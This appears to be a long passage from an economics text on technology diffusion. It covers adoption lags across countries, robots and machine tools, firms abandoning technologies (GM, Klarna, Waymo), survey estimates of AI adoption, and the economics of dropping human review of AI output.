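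Ray found simple patterns in when countries first adopted new technologies. Across four countries, tunnel kilns were adopted 1.6 years later for each additional ten percentage points of energy that came from solid fuels. In shipbuilding, countries adopted new steel-cutting machines about a year and a half sooner for each additional percentage point of their share of world output. Both lines fitted well, but almost any two variables can appear closely related when there are only four or five countries.

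Mansfield, citing Nabseth and Ray, reports that countries that were slow to start using an innovation tended to replace older techniques with it faster once they began, as late-starting firms did. Like a late-starting railroad, a country that waits can learn from others and buy a better version, and it may have less old equipment worth keeping. An early adopter may choose a version that fails. Sweden was early with shuttleless looms, but its first type, the Maxbo, never spread abroad, and the firm that had introduced it closed in 1962.

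A country that adopts a technology later can spread it faster and still finish after the pioneer. For example, if one country starts in 1950 and takes twenty years, and another starts in 1960 and takes twelve, the first finishes in 1970 and the second in 1972. The broader claim that developing countries can spread new technology faster because they start later is popular but highly controversial, according to Perkins and Neumayer. *The diffusion of process innovations in industrialized and developing countries* finds that a country's level of development had only a modest effect on the adoption of four textile and steel innovations.

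The processes took a long time to spread. Ray (1983) returned to them in *The Diffusion of Mature Technologies*, and another follow-up, *Full circle*, appeared in 1989. By then, more than twenty years after the project began, some processes had reached saturation and others were still approaching it.

### When a technology reaches a country

Studies like Nabseth and Ray's require records from individual firms, which do not exist for most countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) instead used national totals, such as the number of telephones or the amount of electricity generated. They used the shape of each country's curve to estimate the adoption lag, which is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in that country.

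Once income and the technology's general growth trend are removed, the model can be simplified to

ln(use) = intensity + β ln(t − τ − D)

where t is the current year, τ the year of invention and D the adoption lag. The expression in brackets is therefore the number of years since the technology arrived. Use grows quickly just after arrival and then more slowly. If β is 1, it grows by about 10 percent a year after ten years and 5 percent a year after twenty.

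Suppose that in 1990 the use of telephones, adjusted in this way, is growing by 10 percent a year in country A and 5 percent in country B. In the model, this means that telephones reached A around 1980 and B around 1970. The effect of B's head start fades over time, and by 2080 it would leave A only 9 percent behind. If A then had half as many telephones as B relative to its income, most of the gap would have to come from the intensity term, which Comin and Mestieri added to the method. This term covers anything that keeps use persistently low, including taxes on the technology or a lack of things it needs, such as roads for trucks.

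The method does not need a record of when the first telephone arrived, but it relies heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. If a government's rapid road building in the 1980s caused a surge in truck use, the model could date the arrival of trucks too late. Comin and Mestieri acknowledge that such influences could bias their estimated lags, although a more flexible version of the model gave similar estimates. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to newer technologies and obtained plausible and precise estimates for only 57 percent of their country-technology pairs.

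The average lags in the three studies are nevertheless close. Comin and Hobijn found 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries, Comin and Mestieri found 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries, and Fink and colleagues found 41 years for 31 technologies. Because the studies share much of their data and method, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement among independent studies would be.

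Comin and Mestieri's main finding is that, over two centuries, the lag before new technologies reach a country has fallen more in poor countries than in rich ones, but the gap in how intensively countries use a technology is wider for recent inventions than for old ones. On average, non-Western countries used technologies 47 percent as intensively as Western ones. In their model, the changes in lags and intensity together account for about three quarters of the growth in the income gap between the two groups from 1820 to 2000.

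*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, an earlier paper by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that differences between countries in the use of a typical technology shrank by about 4 percent a year, which would halve them in 17 years. This seems to contradict the later result, but the two can be reconciled if most of the shrinkage is in the part of the gap caused by late arrival. As in the telephone example, that part fades with time, while a difference in intensity remains.

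### Numerically controlled machine tools

Factory automation is the closest historical parallel to machines taking over work that people used to guide or check. A numerically controlled machine tool follows a program to cut metal, so a machinist doesn't have to steer the cutter by hand. Ray reports that in the 1960s these tools mostly replaced hand operations, although some replaced older automatic machines. They could also do new work, such as drilling 800 very precise holes in a rocket board, with little scrap or inspection.

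Early counts of the tools were unreliable. In 1967 the trade journal *American Machinist* put the number at about 12,500 in the United States and 2,700 in Western Europe, including 60 in France. Ray's project had found 178 in France the year before, in a survey that covered only part of the country's industry.

Adoption depended heavily on the kind of work a country did. France had about as many of the tools as Germany in 1966, although Germany's metalworking industry was almost twice as large. Ray attributes this to France's sizeable aircraft industry, which Germany lacked. Aircraft parts have complicated shapes, and aerospace firms and their suppliers owned about three quarters of the French tools and half of the British ones.

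Romeo (1975), in *Interindustry and interfirm differences in the rates of diffusion of an innovation*, found that numerically controlled machine tools spread faster in American industries with more firms and with firms closer to one another in size. Economists have taken this as a sign that competition speeds diffusion. But a probit model predicts faster diffusion among firms of similar size even without competition, as it did for Davies's British innovations. Romeo studied too few industries to settle which explanation is right. Later work on computer-controlled tools by Karshenas and Stoneman supports the view that differences between firms matter.

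### Robots in Japan and the United States

Industrial robots were largely an American invention, but Japanese firms adopted them faster. Mansfield surveyed 100 major American firms and 75 Japanese ones, and counted the years from the first use of a robot in an industry until half of the major potential users had at least one. The average was 12 years in the United States and 8 in Japan. The two averages cover different industries, so the comparison is fairer within broad groups of industries.

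| Industry | United States (years) | Japan (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 15 | 6 |
| Electrical equipment | 17 | 2 |
| Metals | 3 in steel, 20 in other metals | 9 |
| Machinery | 18 in farm and construction, 16 in industrial, 1 in other | 15 |

Japan was clearly faster in cars and electrical equipment, but the figures for metals and machinery are mixed. Mansfield warned that the one-year figure for other American machinery came from a very small sample.

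He also found that Japan's later start could explain its whole advantage in speed, because Japanese firms could draw on American experience. He had found the same pattern among railroads, and cited Nabseth and Ray as finding it too.

In 1985 the Japanese firms had four to eight times as many robots per 10,000 employees as the American firms, depending on the industry. A late start does not so easily explain this difference. Mansfield attributed much of it to the return that firms required before investing. Japanese firms often bought robots that would return 20 percent a year, while American firms frequently insisted on 30 percent or more. He estimated that the Japanese firms would have used at most half as many robots if they had applied the American standard. Even then, they could have had up to two to four times as many per employee as the American firms.

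Suppose a robot costs $150,000 to buy and install and saves $30,000 a year for each shift it works. Ignoring wear, it returns 20 percent a year in a factory with one shift and 40 percent in a factory with two. A firm that requires a 20 percent return would buy it for either factory, but a firm that requires 30 percent would buy it only for the two-shift factory. The firms could choose differently even if both were well informed about robots. But Mansfield cited evidence that American firms tended to overestimate their cost of capital. If so, they were rejecting robots that would have been profitable.

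These counts do not show how much supervision the robots needed. A robot that an operator watched all day counts the same as one that ran alone, although the second would save far more labour.

### Why automation favours large plants

In the 1960s, numerically controlled tools were concentrated in large firms. According to Ray, companies with more than 500 employees had over 90 percent of the Swedish tools, and companies with more than 1,500 had 85 percent of the British tools surveyed. Of 32 French firms using them, 24 had more than 1,000 employees.

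The same costs make robots more attractive to large plants. A robot must work long hours to pay for itself, so it needs a steady supply of similar tasks. Most Swedish users of numerically controlled tools moved from one shift to two or three, but a workshop with few orders could not fill the extra shifts.

Robots also need people who can program and repair them. In the example above, a factory with two shifts saves $60,000 a year with each robot. A firm that requires a 30 percent return sets aside $45,000 of this for the capital, which leaves $15,000. If a technician costs $60,000 a year, the factory needs at least four robots to cover the salary. A small factory with suitable work for only two would be right to buy none, even though each robot looks profitable before counting the technician's salary. Contractors who maintained robots at several factories would lower this threshold, much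 as hired reapers did for small farms.

Because of this concentration, a count of firms with robots can miss most of the growth, as a count of Spanish savings banks with cash machines would have. Suppose only the 20 largest of an industry's 1,000 factories use robots. If each of them goes from 50 robots to 100, the number of robots doubles, but the share of factories using them stays at 2 percent.

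### Has diffusion become faster?

People who argue that technology now spreads faster usually compare old technologies with recent ones. The adoption lags that Fink and colleagues estimated seem to support their argument.

| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Railway freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
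| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Among technologies invented before 1990, the lag fell by about 0.9 percent for each later year of invention, or 60 percent over a century. Among those invented after 1990, it fell by 5.7 percent a year, but that estimate is based on only three technologies, the 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. Solar power and electric cars do not fit the trend, and their lags depend on a debatable choice of starting date. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a 1973 General Motors prototype, but electric cars were already on sale around 1900, and counting from then would raise the lag from 37 years to about 110.

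The mobile figures also differ from the others because they include everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. A few operators can cover most of a country by putting up masts. Fink and colleagues report that developing countries use 4G 35 percent more intensively than advanced ones. That figure includes people who have a signal but cannot afford a phone, so it does not show that the usual gap in use has reversed.

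Selection also exaggerates the acceleration. Fink and colleagues, like Comin and Mestieri, study major technologies that are already widely used in rich and poor countries. Such a sample can include old inventions that took a century to spread, but only those recent ones that spread quickly. Suppose that in every period a third of successful inventions take 10 years to reach a typical country, a third take 30 and a third take 50. For inventions made a century ago, the average lag would be 30 years. For those made twenty years ago, only the fastest third would have arrived, so the average would be 10. The lag would appear to have fallen by two thirds although nothing had changed. The 4G data end fourteen years after the first commercial network, so they could not contain a long lag.

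Selection is less of a problem for somewhat older technologies. Other evidence also suggests that technologies now cross borders sooner. Mansfield reports that 27 percent of the technologies that American multinationals transferred to subsidiaries in developed countries between 1960 and 1968 were less than five years old, compared with about 75 percent between 1969 and 1978. Comin and colleagues found that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

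None of this shows that technologies spread faster among firms once they have arrived. Electric motors took 31 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of factory horsepower, while the video recorder took less than 20 to go from 10 to 90 percent of households. The difference is weak evidence of acceleration, because a factory often had to rebuild around its motors, while a household could plug a recorder into its television. The washer and the video recorder are easier to compare, since both are household goods, but their buyers also started from different positions. Many homes lacked the running water and electricity that a washer works best with when it first went on sale, while most buyers of a video recorder already had a television.

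The spread of industrial processes has not steadily accelerated. Mansfield's twelve innovations took between 0.9 and 15 years to reach half of the large firms in their industries, compared with averages of 5 to 12 years for machine tools and robots. Robots came after numerically controlled machine tools and built on them, but took more than twice as long to reach half of their potential users in the United States. Mansfield nevertheless thought diffusion might have become somewhat faster over time. Hybrid corn spread through Iowa in the 1930s faster than diesel locomotives later spread through the average railroad's fleet, probably because farmers could change their seed each spring, while railroads could keep old locomotives running for years.

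## Abandonment and reversal after adoption

Most diffusion models assume that a farmer or firm that adopts a technology never gives it up. This is partly because researchers usually count first use, and the number of farmers who have ever planted a new seed cannot fall, even if half of them go back to the old one. Researchers also tend to study technologies that succeeded, whose users had little reason to quit. Knudson's model of semi-dwarf wheat, in which the ceiling on adoption changes over time, is one of the few that allow for discontinuance, or giving up a technology after adopting it.

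### Adding a quitting rate

Suppose each user has a chance d of quitting in any year and then becomes an ordinary non-user, who may adopt again later. The epidemic model becomes

dP/dt = bP(1 − P) − dP

Use stops growing when b(1 − P) = d, so it settles at

P = 1 − d/b

With b = 0.5 and d = 0.1, that is 80 percent. At that level, 8 percent of the population still quits each year and another 8 percent adopts. If d exceeds b, the technology dies out because the first users quit faster than they can persuade others to adopt.

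Collecting the terms in P gives a logistic equation with a slope of b − d, so quitting also slows diffusion. In the table, b stays at 0.5.

| Quitting rate per year | Average time in use | Level at which use settles | 10–90 time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | for ever | 100% | 8.8 years |
| 5% | 20 years | 90% | 9.8 years |
| 10% | 10 years | 80% | 11 years |
| 25% | 4 years | 50% | 18 years |
| 40% | 2.5 years | 20% | 44 years |
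| 60% | 1.7 years | 0 | dies out |

An adoption curve cannot show whether users are abandoning a technology. A technology with a slope of 0.4 that suits only 80 percent of people, and that nobody gives up, follows exactly the same path as the one in the third row. The difference matters to a manufacturer because a more reliable product would keep more users if some are quitting, but would not raise the ceiling if the technology suits only 80 percent of people.

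The model also depends on quitters being willing to return. If they never do, every departure permanently shrinks the pool of potential users. With the same b and d, use rises to about 48 percent and then falls towards zero, by which time 99 percent of people have tried the technology. A survey of only whether people had ever used it would show nearly universal adoption even after almost everyone had stopped.

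### Replacement and disenchantment

In *Diffusion of Innovations*, the sociologist Everett Rogers (2003) distinguishes two kinds of discontinuance. In replacement, a user gives up a technology for a better one, as railroads gave up steam locomotives for diesels. In disenchantment, a user gives up a technology because of dissatisfaction with the results, and may return to the old method.

A chatbot loses users both when companies replace it with a better one and when they rehire staff to answer customers, but only rehiring reverses the automation. A fall in reported use of AI as a whole, such as the apparent dip among large American firms in 2025, is harder to attribute to companies switching products, though it could result from how the survey was done.

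Some users are also more likely to quit than others. Parthasarathy and Bhattacherjee (1998), in *Understanding Post-Adoption Behavior in the Context of Online Services*, surveyed users and found that they could distinguish potential quitters from people who would stay. If users differ in this way, a high quitting rate soon after launch may not last. Suppose half of new users have a 30 percent chance of quitting each year and the other half have a 2 percent chance. The average rate starts at 16 percent but falls to about 6 percent after five years, because most of the remaining users are from the second half.

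### Abandonment by imitation

Firms may also quit because they see others doing so. Greve (1995), in *Jumping Ship*, argues that managers are often very uncertain how well their current strategy, or any alternative, will perform, so they look to other organizations for clues. They should respond most to organizations they can easily observe, such as those with the same corporate owner in another city.

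Greve tested this on radio stations. A station that abandons its format, the type of programming it broadcasts, may lose advertising revenue while it looks for new advertisers. Greve found that abandonment spread through a station's social reference group, the organizations to which its managers compared it. This is evidence that managers consider more than their own results, although stations with the same owner may be following orders from head office.

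The model can include this by letting users copy non-users. If e measures how readily they do so, then

dP/dt = (b − e)P(1 − P) − dP

and use settles at 1 − d/(b − e). With b = 0.5, d = 0.1 and e = 0.2, the level falls from 80 to 67 percent. If e reaches 0.4, the technology dies out, although only a tenth of its users a year would have quit on their own account.

*In search of excellence* (Strang and Macy, 2001) uses a similar idea to explain management fads. In its model of "adaptive emulation", firms that are doing badly copy the practices of firms that are doing well. A firm can therefore adopt a practice after one bad year and drop it after another.

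Firms can adopt a practice and then abandon it even if it is worthless. Suppose profits depend entirely on luck, 10 percent of firms use a practice, and each year the worst-performing quarter of firms copy whatever the most profitable firm does. If the most profitable firm is a user, the share of users jumps to about 33 percent. If the most profitable firm in each of the next two years is a non-user, the share falls to 24 percent and then 18. An observer could easily conclude that firms had taken up a promising method and then discovered its faults.

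Managers' accounts partly support the model. Strang and Still (2004), in *In search of the Èlite*, surveyed reports from managers on benchmarking teams, which study how other companies do things. These managers started from a problem and relied heavily on success stories, as the model assumes, but they said they also paid close attention to prestigious firms. A reversal by a famous company may therefore influence others more than its results justify. *Coevolution in Management Fashion*, by Strang, David and Akhlaghpour, adds consultants to the model. The consultants also copy their most successful peers, so fads can arise even if consultants are not unusually persuasive.

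Abrahamson (1991), in *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, argues that the processes that spread efficient innovations may operate alongside others that spread inefficient ones. The spread of some inefficient practices therefore does not mean that popular practices are usually worthless. A wave of abandonment is also weak evidence that a technology has failed, unless the firms that abandoned it had measured its results themselves.

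### General Motors' robots

In the 1980s General Motors tried to overtake its Japanese competitors by replacing workers with robots. The Tuck School of Business case study *Why Smart Executives Fail* describes how the company's head, Roger Smith, embraced an investment strategy worth almost $45 billion without really understanding the limits of automation. One of the strategy's showpieces was the Hamtramck assembly plant in Detroit, which opened in 1985. *GM's Plants*, a University of Texas student project based on press reports, states that the plant cost $500 million and had 260 robots and 50 automated guided vehicles for moving materials.

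Chaos on the factory floor triggered the reversal. IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* recounts that painting robots sprayed each other, lines stopped for hours while technicians debugged software, and computers sent instructions that put body parts on the wrong cars. According to the University of Texas' *Results*, from the same student project, the monitoring computers produced more data than workers had time to read, so the workers could not adjust the robots in time.

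The plant then removed what its manager, Larry Tibbitts, called "unproved and misapplied technology". Tibbitts recalled that this alone improved production, but he gave more credit to involving employees. Discrepancies per vehicle fell by 73 percent between 1986 and 1991. The comparison starts just after a disastrous opening, so ordinary debugging probably accounts for some of the improvement. The University of Texas' *Failure Reasons* also argues for employee involvement, citing NUMMI, an old GM factory in California that Toyota managed without converting it to high technology. Toyota simplified job classifications, organized workers into teams and gave them more power to stop the line.

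GM gave up on particular machines, but not on robots in general. The Hamtramck site is now Factory Zero, which makes electric vehicles. Ars Technica's *GM installs robots at flagship EV factory after laying off 1,300 workers* (2026) reports that about fifty new robot arms there help attach components on the assembly line. Carscoops cites an estimate by Marick Masters, a professor at Wayne State University, that the labour needed to build a vehicle has fallen by 50 to 70 percent since the 1980s.

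### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, the Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, stopped hiring for more than a year while it expanded its use of AI. In 2024 it announced that AI was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had gone too far in cutting costs and that this had led to "lower quality". The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), a reprint of the Bloomberg interview, reports that he promised customers would always be able to speak to a person.

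The change was much smaller than many headlines implied. Klarna began a pilot with two remote agents and hoped that such recruits would eventually replace the few thousand human agents it was already outsourcing. Siemiatkowski still expected the company's own workforce to shrink from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year. He clarified the remarks less than two weeks later, as March (2025) reports in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*.

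According to Customer Experience Dive (2025), Klarna's AI assistant was still handling two thirds of inquiries in May, and by November the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Quarterly spending on customer service and operations nevertheless rose from $42 million to $50 million over the year. The number of active users grew by 32 percent, so the cost per user fell by about a tenth.

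It is less clear how much quality had suffered. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that customers had complained of generic answers and that the assistant could not handle complicated questions. Klarna said satisfaction had not dropped. Both accounts could be true if the assistant did well on the simple questions that made up most of the total. Leggett also wondered whether the company had exaggerated its savings as it prepared to go public.

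Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, discusses Klarna's case alongside an IBM survey in which only one in four AI projects delivered the promised return. But a project that returns less than promised can still be worth keeping, so we can't tell from the survey how many firms went back to their old methods.

### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has had to withdraw from freeways twice in 2026. In May it stopped freeway rides after its cars drove into construction zones. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, reports that the company updated its software to recognize these zones better and changed its route planning. It began returning to freeways in late July, starting in Phoenix.

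On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Three of them had entered an active construction zone on US Route 101, south of San Francisco, on November 5, and the next day another had tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the department said the problem had recurred after Waymo's earlier corrections. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

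The order covered only California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) lists five areas where Waymo had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Driverless rides on city streets continued, and so did freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. Waymo therefore went back to human supervision on freeways while it worked on the problem, a change that would not appear in a count of cities with driverless taxis.

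### When to repair and when to quit

A firm whose new system fails can return to the old method or try to fix the system. Let R be the cost of trying, including losses in the meantime, and p the chance that the repair works. Let G be the advantage of the repaired system over the old method, and S the cost of going back. Going back now costs S. Trying the repair costs R and then brings either a gain of G or, if it fails, the cost S after all. Repair is the better choice if

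p(G + S) > R

Suppose R is $2 million, G is $3 million and p is 50 percent. If the firm can go back for free, it should, because the left side is only $1.5 million. If going back would cost $2 million, the left side rises to $2.5 million and the firm should try the repair. A firm may therefore persist with a failing system simply because going back is expensive.

Each failed repair also gives the firm reason to lower p. If p falls to 30 percent in the second case, the left side drops to $1.5 million and the firm should go back. Waymo's second round of incidents was more damaging than the first because it cast doubt on the fix as well as the original software. A firm may also omit the risk to other people, such as construction workers on a freeway, from R. This is a reason for a regulator to make the decision.

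Some failures come from using a sound technology for the wrong job. Ansari, Fiss and Zajac (2010) analyse how a poor technical, cultural or political fit leads organizations to adapt a practice as they implement it. Leggett recommends this kind of adaptation for customer service, where AI answers simple questions and people handle the rest. This works only if the firm can tell which questions are simple. Waymo could easily separate freeways from city streets, but a customer's question that seems simple may turn out to be complicated halfway through the conversation.

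### What makes return costly

Salter's rule for replacing old machines also applies to switching back to them after a firm has scrapped them. In the earlier example, the old machine cost 80 cents a unit to run and 30 cents a unit to buy. Suppose the new machine was expected to cost 60 cents a unit to run but actually costs 95. A firm that kept its old machine should go back to it, but a firm that scrapped it would have to pay 110 cents a unit to buy and run another, so it should keep using the new one.

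Skills can be harder to replace than machines. Leggett said that Klarna had laid off representatives who knew how the company worked, and new recruits start without that knowledge. The older American factories that gave up good management practices when they adopted AI may face a similar problem, because they would have to rebuild habits that took years to form.

A firm can make it easier to reverse automation by retaining people who can do the work. If the firm has a 10 percent chance each year of needing to reverse, and a standby team would then save it $2 million, the team is worth up to $200,000 a year. But paying the team reduces the savings from automation, and its members must do some of the work regularly to keep their skills.

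## How fast AI working without supervision could spread

How many firms will need such a standby team, and how soon, depends on how fast AI takes over work that people now do or check. Figures on AI adoption are a poor guide because they don't separate very different arrangements. An insurer would count as an AI user in a survey if its clerks used a chatbot to word their letters, if AI drafted decisions on claims for a clerk to approve one by one, or if AI paid claims that nobody read first. The last is autonomous operation, even if a manager audits a sample every month.

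The simplest measure, whether a firm uses AI at all, is the only one with data covering several years. Evidence on work delegated to AI comes mainly from AI companies' own records, and nobody publishes regular figures on how widely AI operates autonomously across an economy.

### Counting the firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI since September 2023 in a survey it publishes every two weeks. At first it asked whether a firm had used AI in the past two weeks in "producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that use by that measure rose from 3.7 percent of firms to about 10 percent by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, which includes simple tasks such as drafting emails. The rate jumped to between 17 and 18 percent, so the two series cannot be joined.

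According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share of firms using AI stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December to early May. In early May, it was 37 percent among firms with at least 250 employees and about 40 percent in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, but 14 percent in retail.

Just before the question changed, AI use among large firms seemed to be falling. Apollo's *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies* showed the rate at firms with more than 250 employees falling from about 14 percent in July 2025 to 12 percent by September. ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* called the decline small and perhaps temporary. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6* shows that a new sample of firms started on July 14. Because Apollo plotted an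 average of six surveys, a lower rate in the new sample would have looked like a gradual decline. Nobody has shown that the new sample caused the dip, but because of the timing, the dip is weak evidence that large firms were giving up AI.

Later figures also show the opposite trend, with AI use rising at the largest firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculated the same kind of average under the broader question and found that use rose from around 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in early October. On October 19 the Bureau changed the wording again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with a presidential order. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which republishes the Census figures, puts use across all firms at 24.6 percent in the last survey before this change and at 24.2 and 25.0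 percent in the first two after it.

### Why other surveys find much higher rates

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69 percent of the firms were using AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the American part of this survey with the Census figures and with a survey of individual workers. The table also includes an employment-weighted Census figure from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) and a figure from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, cited in *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026).

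| What counts | Date | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% |
| US workers who use generative AI for work | Nov 2025 | 41% |
| US workers who used it for work every day of the past week | Nov 2025 | 12% |
| US firms whose executives report AI use, weighted by employment | Nov 2025 | 78% |
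| Ramp's US business customers that paid for AI that month | Sept 2026 | 56% |

Allen attributes most of the differences to which firms each survey samples and how it weights them. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of workers. About 90 percent of the firms answering the Census have fewer than 50 employees, compared with 38 percent in the executive survey.

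Weighting explains only part of the 60-point gap between the Census and the executives, though, since it raises the Census rate by 14 points, from 18 to 32 percent. Allen's other suggestions probably matter more than the note implies. Some firms may take the Census question to mean substantial use, about a tenth of respondents say they do not know, and executives may feel they ought to be using AI. Only about 10 percent of firms reply to the Census survey, and they may differ from the rest. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that the payment data miss free tools and AI built into other software.

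A technology can also be widely adopted but used very little. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and about nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms in the past three years.

### An estimate from the Census series

The Census figures from November 2025 to early October 2026 use one wording throughout, so they allow a rough estimate of the slope. Use rose from 17.3 percent in the survey ending on November 16 to 24.6 percent in the one ending on October 4, a gap of 0.88 years. With a ceiling of 100 percent, the log-odds rose from ln(17.3/82.7) = −1.56 to ln(24.6/75.4) = −1.12, and

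b = 0.444 / 0.88 ≈ 0.50

10–90 time = 4.39 / 0.50 ≈ 9 years

If AI turns out to suit only some firms, the same two observations give a steeper curve that ends sooner.

| Assumed ceiling | Slope | 10–90 time | Users in October 2028 | Users in October 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 8.7 years | 47% | 80% |
| 60% | 0.61 | 7.2 years | 42% | 56% |
| 40% | 0.84 | 5.2 years | 36% | 40% |

We cannot yet tell from the data which of these ceilings is right. A ceiling of 40 percent looks low, since adoption among the largest firms has already reached that level, but more than half of American firms have fewer than five employees, and some of them may never have a use for AI.

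The slope also depends on the dates chosen. Starting from the survey ending on January 25, 2026, when 18.9 percent of firms used AI, gives a 10–90 time of 9.0 years. Starting two weeks later, when the figure had fallen to 17.5 percent, gives 6.7 years. Eleven months of noisy data can support a rough estimate such as "five to ten years", but not a more exact one.

AI use appears to be spreading more than three times as fast as electric motors, which took about 30 years. That comparison overstates the difference, because the figures for motors are shares of horsepower, while the Census counts a firm as using AI after a single use in two weeks. A better comparison is any use of electricity in North Carolina's cotton mills, which took 20 years to spread, still at least twice as long as AI appears to be taking. AI has the advantage that most firms already own the computers and internet connections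 it needs, whereas a mill had to buy motors and wait for a power line.

Firms have lately predicted their own use of AI well. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared firms' expectations with what happened six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14 percent. In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were.

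### From use to delegation

The estimate dates the first use of AI but gives almost no indication of when people will stop checking the results. Tabarrok reports that 85 percent of firms using generative AI use it to write or edit documents and emails, and that 64 percent of AI users changed nothing in the business to use it. Someone normally reads an email before sending it. A firm can therefore count as an AI user in the Census data years before it lets AI act alone, or without ever doing so.

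The Census Bureau asked firms more detailed questions about AI between November 2025 and February 2026. Among firms using AI, 44 percent said it enhanced work that an employee was already doing, 11 percent said it did something nobody had done before, and 10 percent said it performed a task that an employee used to do. Since 18 percent of firms used AI, this last group was about 2 percent of all firms. Bonney and colleagues found that 71 percent of the firms replacing tasks had done so for only a small number of them. AI had therefore taken over more than a few tasks at roughly half a percent of American firms, and people may still have been reviewing its output there.

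AI use is narrow as well as light. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 percent of AI users applied it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. It also reports that only 2 percent of firms had cut jobs because of AI.

Records from AI companies show that customers are delegating more to AI, but these customers are keener on AI than most people. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) classified conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The share in which users handed over a complete task, with little back-and-forth, rose from 27 percent in late 2024 to 39 percent in August 2025. Among firms that connected their own software directly to Claude, 77 percent of use was automated, compared with about half of conversations in the chat product. They could not tell whether users were delegating more because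 the models had improved, because users had learned to trust the models, or because the mix of users had changed.

The rise was interrupted. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that collaborative use had increased slightly by February, both in chat and in direct connections.

How much people delegate also depends on the product. Anthropic (2026) introduced a measure of the autonomy that users give Claude. On the 1-to-5 scale in its June edition, autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, which carries out long tasks on a user's computer, than in Anthropic's chat and office products. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the same tasks. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in the chat and office products but a single instruction in Claude Code. The gap was still 0.26 points when the same model, Sonnet, did the work, so some of the barrier to delegation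 is product design, which companies can change quickly.

None of these measures shows whether people checked the result. The person who gave Claude Code a single instruction may have read every line of the blog post before publishing it. Automated business use is closer to autonomous operation because a program sends the request, but the answer may still go to an employee for approval.

### When a firm can stop checking

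In Esposito and Zhang's model of automation, a firm gives a task to AI once computing, plus human review and correction, costs less than having a person do the task. If a task takes an employee an hour at $60, and reviewing and correcting AI's version takes 15 minutes, which costs $15, AI is worth using as long as the computing costs less than $45.

Dropping the review is a separate decision. Let R be the cost of checking one result and f the share of results that fail. Let L be the extra cost of discovering a failure after it has taken effect instead of before. The firm saves money by not checking if

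fL < R

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, in which a new model learns from data, but in only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The last column of the table is based on an assumed cost of $15 per check.

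| Task | Success | Failure | Checking is worthwhile if a late discovery costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 21% | $71 |
| Research tasks of two to four hours | 46% | 54% | $28 |
| Code for serving models | 25% | 75% | $20 |

A mistake in serious work usually costs more than $71 to fix, so at these rates a firm would keep checking nearly everything. If a mistake found late costs $500, the success rate would have to reach 97 percent before the firm saved money by not checking. The calculation treats all failures as hidden. When an agent reports that it is stuck, the failure does no damage, so a firm could stop having a person check the work sooner.

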